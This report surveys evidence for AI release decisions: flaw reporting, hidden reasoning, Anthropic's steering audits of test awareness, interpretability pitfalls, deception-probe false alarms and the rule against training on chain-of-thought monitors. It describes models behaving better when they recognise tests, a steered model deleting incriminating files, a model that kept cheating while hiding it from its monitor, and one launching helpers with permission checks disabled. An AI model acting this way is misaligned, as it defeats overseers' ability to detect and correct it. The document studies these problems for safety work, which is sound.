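Carlini and colleagues had to work out which companies to warn. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a routine process for such warnings. Researchers would file reports in a standard format, companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who sent them, and shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The 34 authors include specialists in security, law and social science, as Longpre and Appel (2025) note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

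The last part, a shared reporting channel, is the most useful addition to the 2024 proposal. Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others' customers exposed. A shared channel would also have given the researchers who made the refusal finding somewhere to report it.

But it would have to be secure, because a collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers. It would also need different deadlines for different flaws. Ninety days was enough for Google and OpenAI to change an interface, but a company that has to retrain a model might need longer.

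### Hidden chains of thought

Users who try to obtain a model's full chain of thought can also lose access. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and withheld the original. It cited the user experience, its competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning. OpenAI argued that monitoring would work only if the model was free to write what it was thinking, so it didn't want to train the model to keep its chain of thought presentable. It also didn't want to show users a chain of thought without that training.

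That month OpenAI emailed people who had tried to make the model reveal its reasoning, warning that they could lose access for further violations. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in generative AI, received one of the emails and complained that the policy hindered safety testing.

Anthropic was more open at first, showing the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With Claude 4 that May, it began to summarise longer chains of thought and told developers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

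Competition is the most convincing reason for secrecy, because a rival can train its own model on the full text of the reasoning. User experience is a weak reason, since a company could hide the text by default and let researchers switch it on. Monitoring is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every customer, but a company could still show it to researchers who agreed to keep it confidential.

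Researchers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can't tell what it leaves out. For example, a count of how often the model mentions being tested depends on whether the summary keeps those remarks. Tricking the model into repeating its reasoning is a poor substitute even when the model complies, because it may make up a plausible version and outsiders have no original to compare it with.

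In 2026, METR and Transluce are among the outsiders who read the raw reasoning of closed models, under agreements with the companies. The European Commission could also demand that reasoning during an inspection. Independent researchers have neither option, so the dependable way for them to study complete chains of thought is to use an open model.

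## Release decisions that rest on internal evidence

Anthropic can run experiments on its closed models that outside researchers can't, and since September 2025 it has used some of these experiments to judge new models before release. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe how a company tested a model and what risks it found. Much of this evidence concerns whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it didn't recognise them as tests.

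### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its test awareness turned down

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believed was the first white-box audit of a frontier language model before release. There was reason to doubt the model's good results on behavioural tests. In 100 invented scenarios that offered an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself, Sonnet 4.5 never took the opportunity, but in over 80% of its answers it said the scenario looked like a test.

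Anthropic used a feature dictionary trained on one middle layer to compare the final model with an early checkpoint from the last stage of training. It ranked the dictionary's entries by how much their activation had risen. On tests for misconduct, the ten entries that rose most included those labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". For the 100 scenarios, Anthropic measured activation only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have caused the rise.

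The researchers then steered the model away from fourteen directions that might represent this awareness. Ten were dictionary entries, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. Steering away from any of the fourteen made the model mention tests less often in the 100 scenarios, and for some directions it also made the model misbehave.

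| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misconduct normally | Misconduct with awareness suppressed | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Chances to commit financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In one scenario, company emails revealed that a scan would soon expose the model's misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to touch the incriminating files, but when researchers suppressed one direction in its activations, it finished its routine work and deleted them.

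Strong steering can damage a model, and damage alone might cause misconduct. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random dictionary entries at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misconduct. The 8–9% is the worst result from fourteen directions, so it's fair to compare it with the worst of the ten controls, and the difference is still clear. But the controls matched only the strength used for the chosen dictionary entries, while the strength of the four prompt-pair directions varied. Anthropic had also tuned all the strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that left the answers coherent.

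Steering also doesn't show that these directions drive the model's ordinary behaviour. To check, Anthropic sampled 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier checkpoint. Among answers that didn't mention a test, four of the dictionary entries predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Awareness of tests therefore seems to explain a small part of the variation between answers.

Anthropic concluded that it also explained part of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Even with the most harmful steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, which were already on the market. This comparison was the main way the internal evidence supported release. The argument is reasonable for a modest upgrade, but it assumes that the older models were safe enough. It also gets weaker as models improve, because a more capable model can do more damage at the same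 rate of misconduct.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic extended the method in later cards. It steered Claude Opus 4.6 during automated audits and tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge. For Claude Mythos Preview, it monitored activations on a large scale in transcripts from reinforcement learning. An unofficial summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists some of the dictionary entries for that model, including "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

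Meanwhile, the models' written remarks were becoming less reliable as evidence. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's measure of how often a model mentions being tested. But in a passage quoted in the newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic conceded that the model could often recognise a test without mentioning it. Later, Mythos 5.1 was among the best of the models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

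The 43% mentioned earlier, from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, is the share of audit transcripts in which a judge model scored the link between awareness and a concrete choice at 6 or more out of 10. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema.

The Mythos 5.2 card is less useful for a release decision than the 2025 Sonnet 4.5 card, even though its measurement covers more, because it does not estimate the effect of awareness on behaviour, an omission cheema criticised. It shows that awareness often affected a choice, but not whether the model would have chosen something worse without it. The Sonnet 4.5 card gave readers a rough idea of how much misconduct the tests might have missed.

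Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but thinks the company gathers a lot of data for such ratings and then decides them based on "vibes".

The internal readings don't seem to have affected the rating much. The rating had been "very low" before the August risk report, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests. It lists the white-box work under the reliability of the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses that assessment for one of four arguments that a severe, undetected fault throughout the model's behaviour is very unlikely. The other three rest on earlier models, on adversarially designed training and on how Anthropic trained the models in question. The report also acknowledges that models may be aware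 of being tested more often than the company believes.

No outsider checked the readings for the card. METR (2026) wrote a section of the card on how well Mythos 5.2 can do AI research, based on API access and information from Anthropic.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to publish a comparable internal audit with its releases. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the chain of thought, and Goodfire's findings about the internals of its models go mostly to the company's own researchers. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of interpretability research and uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, but those probes safeguard models already in use rather than help decide whether to release them.

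Critics can find fault with Anthropic's evidence because the company is open about it, but they have nothing similar from its rivals to examine. A rule that only required companies to describe any internal evidence they used could reward a company for using none.

### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. The results appeared to show brain activity because the scanner had measured thousands of small regions, and a few had by chance crossed the threshold for a finding.

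*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. But several explanations of a neural network may fit the same recorded activations, so more data of the same kind may not show which is right.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran an AI version of the salmon experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained feature dictionaries on the activations of language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. An automated system then described each entry and tested whether the description predicted when the entry would activate. The descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models.

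Even a random network passes along information about the words it receives, and text is full of patterns. A dictionary entry may respond to legal language because legal documents use the same words, whether or not the model has learned anything about law. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the concept.

The same doubt applies to the labels in the Sonnet 4.5 card. The entry numbers run past one million, and ranking that many entries will always produce a top ten. On the financial crime test, the entry that rose most was labelled as sexual role play. Others in the top ten responded to technical formatting, or to Japanese characters and certain English words. After seeing the lists, Anthropic chose four entries because they appeared to be connected to artificial situations.

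The steering results answer much of this objection. An untrained network has no good behaviour to disrupt, and steering with random entries didn't disrupt Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. It is still uncertain whether the chosen entries represent awareness of tests or something broader, such as a sense that a text is fiction.

### Simple probes and unfamiliar inputs

Feature dictionaries take a lot of computing power to build, so they should do something that tools that need less computing power can't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether they do in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt absent from the training examples.

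An ordinary probe, which can use all of a layer's activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single dictionary entry couldn't properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about twenty entries worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team therefore reduced its work on dictionaries. Dictionaries can still help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for, which a probe can't do, but a company that already knows what it wants to detect should try the probe first.

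An explanation of a model can also fail when researchers move to new text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model. In each of four collections of text, including Wikipedia and a set of books, they found the sentences that most activated each neuron and looked for what those sentences had in common. A neuron that seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection could seem to represent a quite different one in another. Someone who checked only one collection would have found many examples supporting a simple explanation that might not hold for other text.

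Simple probes can fail too. In work on probes for Gemini published in January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs were much longer than those in training. This matters for release decisions because customers will give a model inputs that the company didn't think to test. Testing a probe on new examples from the same source as its training data gives little evidence of how well it will work on those inputs.

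### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own, and judged that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter. These behaviours occur in large models that act as agents, work in complicated environments and reason at length. A dictionary produces a new set of readings for each piece of text, so a long task produces far more readings than anyone can interpret.

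The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a measurable task that stands in for it. It tries prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought before anything more complicated. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example of simple steering doing better than complex methods. The model's system card supports this only partly. It shows that the simple method was good enough to try first, but in the automated audits one dictionary entry and one prompt-pair direction each increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and Anthropic hadn't matched their steering strengths.

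One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding results within ten years would have ruled out much of the best science, because nobody can plan the most important discoveries that way. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers compare interpretability with methods that study the model from outside and take less effort, so they keep the techniques that win this comparison rather than those that explain the model. The post also criticises tools that translate activations into plain language, because users can't trace which part of an activation led to the description, and the tool may describe thoughts that the model never had.

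These reasons justify continued funding for slow research, but they do little to justify a lower standard for release decisions, which companies make within weeks with the tools they have. A method that may explain models in ten years can't support a claim about this month's model until somebody shows that it works on that kind of claim.

Introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill the gaps. Detection at that level would be valuable for finding problems, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model has none, since a dangerous plan might be among the things it misses.

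### What better evidence would require

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an interpretability claim as a statistical inference about causes, which means testing it against rival explanations and saying how uncertain it is. The finding that awareness of tests accounts for some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour is a useful example of a claim to treat this way.

A baseline shows whether a simpler method gives the same answer. Anthropic could rewrite the scenarios to be more realistic until the model stopped mentioning tests, then measure the rate of misconduct. If this gave the same 8–9% as steering, two different methods would support the estimate. If it gave 30%, steering would have missed most of the misconduct.

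Anthropic's random directions were a good control, and the company could add others. Using directions as strong as the prompt-pair ones would remove the difference in strength from the original comparison. Directions related to fiction but unrelated to testing would help show which concept mattered. For claims that rest on a dictionary's labels, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained network and discard any type of finding that also appears there.

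Researchers can also test a method on a model with a known fault, as in the hidden-objective audit. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested steering this way in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it recognised an evaluation and to leave them out in real use. They then steered it with a direction taken from the model as it was before this training. The steered model left out the hints, as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is the best available support for Anthropic's method, but the researchers had planted a harmless habit with a clear cue, and misconduct that arises in ordinary training may be harder to bring out.

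Preregistration, which is routine in drug trials, means recording the planned analysis before seeing the results. Anthropic could publish, or give to an outside evaluator, the directions it will suppress, its rule for choosing how strongly to suppress them, and the rate of misconduct that would delay release. That rate matters most because, without a preset threshold, a company can interpret almost any result as acceptable, especially when a launch date is near. Anthropic could still explore, reporting unexpected findings separately and testing them on the next model.

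Replication by people outside the company is the hardest standard to meet for a closed model. Heidari and colleagues found similar signs of test awareness in open models, which makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but can't confirm its numbers. An embedded evaluator could rerun the analysis on the original model using directions and scenarios the evaluator chose. Rerunning the company's code would catch calculation errors but repeat any poor design choices.

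These checks take time, and a company must repeat some of them for each model because training can change how a model represents a concept. It needn't apply all of them to a preliminary finding that it uses only to decide where to look. But if it cites a reading as a reason to release a model, it should be able to show at least a baseline, a control and a test on a known fault.

### When most alarms are false

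Even a detector that passes these tests can give misleading results if the fault is rare. Suppose a company runs a deception probe on one million transcripts, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe catches 90% of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

These figures aren't extreme. Anthropic set a text monitor for one of its Sonnet 4.5 tests to flag about 1% of harmless transcripts. It also found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The 90% is an assumption and is probably generous.

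There are 100 deceptive transcripts, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999. The chance that a flagged transcript is deceptive is therefore

*90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%*.

In general, if a fraction *p* of transcripts has the fault, the probe catches a fraction *s* of those, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the chance that an alarm is real is

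*sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))*.

Catching every deceptive transcript would raise the answer only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| Innocent transcripts flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

For an alarm to be right about half the time, the false-alarm rate must be about as low as the rate of the fault itself. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. A probe that wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent transcripts would usually raise no alarms in a test on 1,000 of them, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish it from a probe with ten times the false-alarm rate.

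The total number of alarms also wouldn't show whether any were real. At the 1% rate, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 in either direction by chance, enough to hide the 90 real ones. Somebody would have to read the flagged transcripts, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each.

A second detector can screen out many of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes. If it also caught 90% of deception and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent transcripts, independently of the first, both detectors would flag about 81 deceptive transcripts and 100 innocent ones. The chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 45%. The second detector would help little if both misread the same harmless phrase. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from one family of models and may agree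 because they share assumptions.

How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does with them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with cautious safeguards, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the user then got an answer from a less capable model, so each mistake did little harm. But a company that delayed a release after every alarm might never release anything, so it has to investigate alarms before acting on them.

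People who expect most alarms to be false may also investigate carelessly. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat, the automatic grader flagged very little cheating, and the few cases it flagged looked like grader errors. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference materially changed what its solutions did.

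## The proposed rule against training on what monitors read

A company can also make a good monitor unreliable by how it trains the model. Suppose a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and flags any plan to cheat. If the company then lowers the model's reward whenever the monitor flags something, the model can recover its reward either by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and the company can't tell from the monitor which has happened. Many safety researchers therefore favour a professional rule against rewarding or punishing a model in training for what its chain of thought or activations show.

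The rule rests on an old argument that a measure stops working once it becomes a target. If a hospital cuts the budget of wards that report many errors, reports will fall whether or not the wards make fewer errors, and the hospital will lose its best way of finding out whether they do. Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique", according to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025).

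### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

The main evidence comes from an experiment that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and had a weaker model monitor its chain of thought. The monitor worked well when its verdict wasn't used in training, because reasoning models often write down what they are about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example. Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

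This shows that the danger is real when developers apply the pressure deliberately and for long enough, but not how little pressure it takes, which matters a great deal when a company breaks the rule by accident.

### What 41 researchers asked for

The paper by Korbak and colleagues came out in July 2025 with 41 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. All wrote in a personal capacity. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were among its four endorsers. Three of the authors, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, are the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

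They give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal a bad plan. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a piece of text. To send an intermediate result back to the first layer, the model has to write it down, so a long enough line of reasoning must pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Propensity is probably easier to train away.

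Korbak and colleagues ask developers to build standard tests of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing. They also ask developers to publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

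They do not ask for a ban. If grading a model's reasoning steps made it much better aligned with only a small loss of monitorability, they think a developer could reasonably accept that loss. They also make no recommendation on showing chains of thought to users, because doing so creates pressure to make them presentable.

The paper leaves open how monitorable a model must be before anyone can rely on monitoring, how much training pressure is tolerable, and whether models could hide their reasoning on purpose without such training. On the last question, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some reassurance in March 2026. That reassurance may not last, because Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what it wrote.

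### Who follows the rule, and who has broken it

OpenAI has made the clearest commitment. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a policy against directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use looser wording in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, where they write that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought, which leaves room for weak pressure. They also promise monitorability results in future system cards for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of the company's safety strategy.

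When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it had not said publicly whether it trained against chains of thought, and neither had Google DeepMind or xAI. European rules may make it harder for companies to withhold this information. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, the reporting Korbak and colleagues wanted becomes a filing to the AI Office.

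Both OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed chains of thought to the systems that set rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the Anthropic cases.

| Company | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Exposure, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid it |
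| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error affecting under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate error affecting about 8% of training episodes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini | Graders could read the chain of thought in some runs |

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with a new automated system and found that it had unknowingly made the mistake with several models in a row, breaking its own rule.

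OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability. Giving the graders access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly steady. Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

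The remaining concern is about rare remarks. Graders with access to the chain of thought scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. The affected share of the training would be

*1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%*,

or 15 attempts in a million. OpenAI's measurements would probably miss an effect that small. Yet training runs at this scale are so large that even 0.0015% of one might involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject. The model could have learned to leave such remarks out while its monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer tentatively puts the chance that the accident suppressed this sort of evidence at 3%.

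OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had, and saw no substantial change in the properties it tested. It didn't test rare admissions of bad intentions, which might respond to training at a different speed. Outsiders can't calculate the pressure because OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as commercially sensitive. But it showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

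### How to catch a breach

The evidence of a breach is in the training system. Nobody can reliably detect one by reading the finished model's chains of thought, because a model that behaves well and one that has learned to appear well behaved may write the same things.

Redwood's simplest suggestion is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If a fraction *q* of episodes exposes the chain of thought, the chance of finding at least one in *n* samples is

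*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*.

If an error affects 8% of samples, a random check of 100 has about a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected sample. If it affects 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so small breaches need an automatic test. A developer can change only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and see whether the score changes. If it does, the grader is reading the chain of thought.

Redwood guesses that someone could have noticed the larger Anthropic error in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for preventing such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. That is very little work for a company training frontier models. The rule is also unusually well suited to verification by an outside assessor, who would need neither the model's weights nor interpretability skills. The assessor would need to see what goes into the graders, and OpenAI's published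 summary of METR's access to its largest reinforcement learning run doesn't mention that.

### The case for training on internal signals

Most of the dispute is about activations. In the forum post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a Google DeepMind researcher points out that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers do this with a model's answers every day, and experiments are needed to show whether activations are more fragile. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may also be easier to specify through a model's internals. If that worked, it would help with models' awareness of being tested, which complicated Anthropic's release decisions.

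Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each training update into parts that people can understand, then keep the part that improves arithmetic and leave out the part that teaches pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate part fails, but Goodfire says other algorithms can achieve this. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* grants that this differs from punishing a model for bad thoughts, though its author doesn't know whether the difference is enough.

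Supporters of this work propose several conditions:

- The probe should read a frozen copy of the model. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the model in training couldn't earn rewards by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never looked at them.
- Developers should train with one set of tools and test with another. Goodfire suggests cheap tools such as feature dictionaries for training, and slower, more thorough ones for a check before release.
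- Developers should be wary of refitting the probe again and again during training. After training against one fixed probe, researchers can probably fit a new one. The Google DeepMind researcher fears that constant refitting would produce a model that no probe can read.
- Nobody should use these methods near a frontier training run without extensive tests.

Goodfire reports that its probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This is the supporters' best evidence. But people can check a false statement against the facts, so Goodfire could find out whether the probe still worked. With deception, a probe that detects nothing could mean that the model had become honest or that the probe could no longer read it. Researchers would first have to try the method on models with planted faults, as in the auditing games.

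The main reply is that a developer who trains on answers can still check the chain of thought, and one who has made the chain of thought unreliable can still check the activations. If the activations become misleading too, no independent check remains. The Google DeepMind researcher answers that "internals" covers many tools, and that one may still work when another breaks. That is possible, but Goodfire itself concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be of one another.

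Critics also worry about the burden of proof. One commenter on the Google DeepMind researcher's post expects companies to adopt any method that seems to stop cheating unless somebody has shown that it teaches models to hide it. The researcher thought companies were unlikely to do this soon because frontier training systems are so hard to change, but another commenter estimated that the work would take a few days. The researcher also doubted that Goodfire planned to sell this kind of training to frontier companies. Goodfire now works on OpenAI's training runs, although that doesn't mean OpenAI rewards its models based on their activations.

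On frontier models, the critics currently have the stronger case, because nobody has a held-back detector of deception that is well trusted. That is a poor reason to oppose experiments on small models, which are the only way to find out whether the conditions work.

### Pressure that the rule doesn't cover

A company could obey the rule and still end up with a model it can't monitor. Training on final answers can also change the chain of thought, and a new model trained on an older one's outputs may inherit its behavior. Redwood Research therefore thinks it would be a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too much on this one rule.

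Even an ordinary training setting that isn't aimed at monitors may affect whether a model's reasoning matches what it does. In a small comparison, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, looked at two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks after being asked not to. One run included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. That model's reasoning no longer matched what it did, while the other model's still did.

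More capable models can also do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found this in models with better pretraining and in some with new designs. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests show many of the properties that make models monitorable weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every frontier company to publish how much its models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has.

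One possible remedy would itself break a strict version of the rule. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

*I = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)*,

where *H* stands for uncertainty. The reward involves no monitor and no judgement about whether the reasoning looks good, so a model gains nothing by sounding innocent. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

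A rule against training on a monitor's verdict would allow the method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, but a rule against any grading of chains of thought would forbid it. The narrower rule therefore seems better, provided that companies disclose any reward that depends on the reasoning. The paper cautions that it is not yet known how well the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tried to evade monitoring.

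## Ethics review of experiments on models

Researchers can train a model to sabotage work, or steer it until it misbehaves, without approval from an ethics board. In the United States, universities' institutional review boards grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The boards protect human subjects, and experiments on a model's activations usually don't involve any.

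The boards also don't normally consider the effects of publishing the results. The Common Rule, the federal regulation they work under, tells them to ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, people generally take this to mean that boards should not review risks to society. A board could therefore stop a study because it might upset ten volunteers, but it would have had no say over the refusal finding, even though that finding made the safeguards on open models easier to remove.

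### When personal data bring an experiment under the rules

Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a living person can be a human subject if researchers obtain, study or generate "identifiable private information" about them, even if the researchers never meet them. The word "generate" is relevant to experiments on language models because a model can write out personal details that the researcher has never seen.

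In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often language models repeat personal information exactly. They gave the open model Pythia-6.9b the text that came before each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the original documents. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, or about 66. The smallest model they tested, with about a fortieth as many weights, reproduced 2.7%.

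A study that tries to extract personal details from a model may need an ethics board's approval, depending on whether the details are private. Private information includes anything people gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. A phone number on a plumber's website probably doesn't count, but one from a leaked patient file would. Researchers can't know in advance which kind a model will produce, so they should consult the board before they start.

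Experiments on internals can raise the same question. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) describes a method for finding neurons that contribute to leaks of private information. The method uses gradients to score neurons on a set of private samples and selects those that score highly across the set. It then separates the neurons that matter in every language from those that matter in only one, and switches them off to test what still leaks. The purpose is to protect privacy, but if the samples describe real people, a board should review the plan. Researchers could avoid the problem by training a model on the details of invented people.

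The Common Rule also leaves out some research that does use private data, because it covers only research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. A company that pays for its own experiments may therefore have no board to review them.

European data protection law applies regardless of who funds the research. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. National authorities decide case by case, considering every method that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data.

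Interpretability research could change whether a particular model counts as personal data. If someone publishes an easy way to extract memorised personal details from the weights, people may become reasonably likely to use it. A university that keeps a copy of the model might then be storing personal data and have legal duties as a result.

### How a proposal moves through Stanford's review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to consider harm to society, which ethics boards leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that it has power because researchers who win a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI can't receive the money until they complete the review.

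Suppose a Stanford team wants a grant to find out how an open model represents refusal. The team submits a proposal and a statement on the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. The team must also name principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project will apply them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

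HAI first judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two academics read each one, usually one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, though the applicants never see the rating. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and either clears a project or asks its team to respond. In its response, the refusal team might promise to warn developers before publishing and to share its code only on request.

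The panel's chairs continue the exchange until they are satisfied. They can recommend against funding but treat this as a last resort, and HAI makes the final decision.

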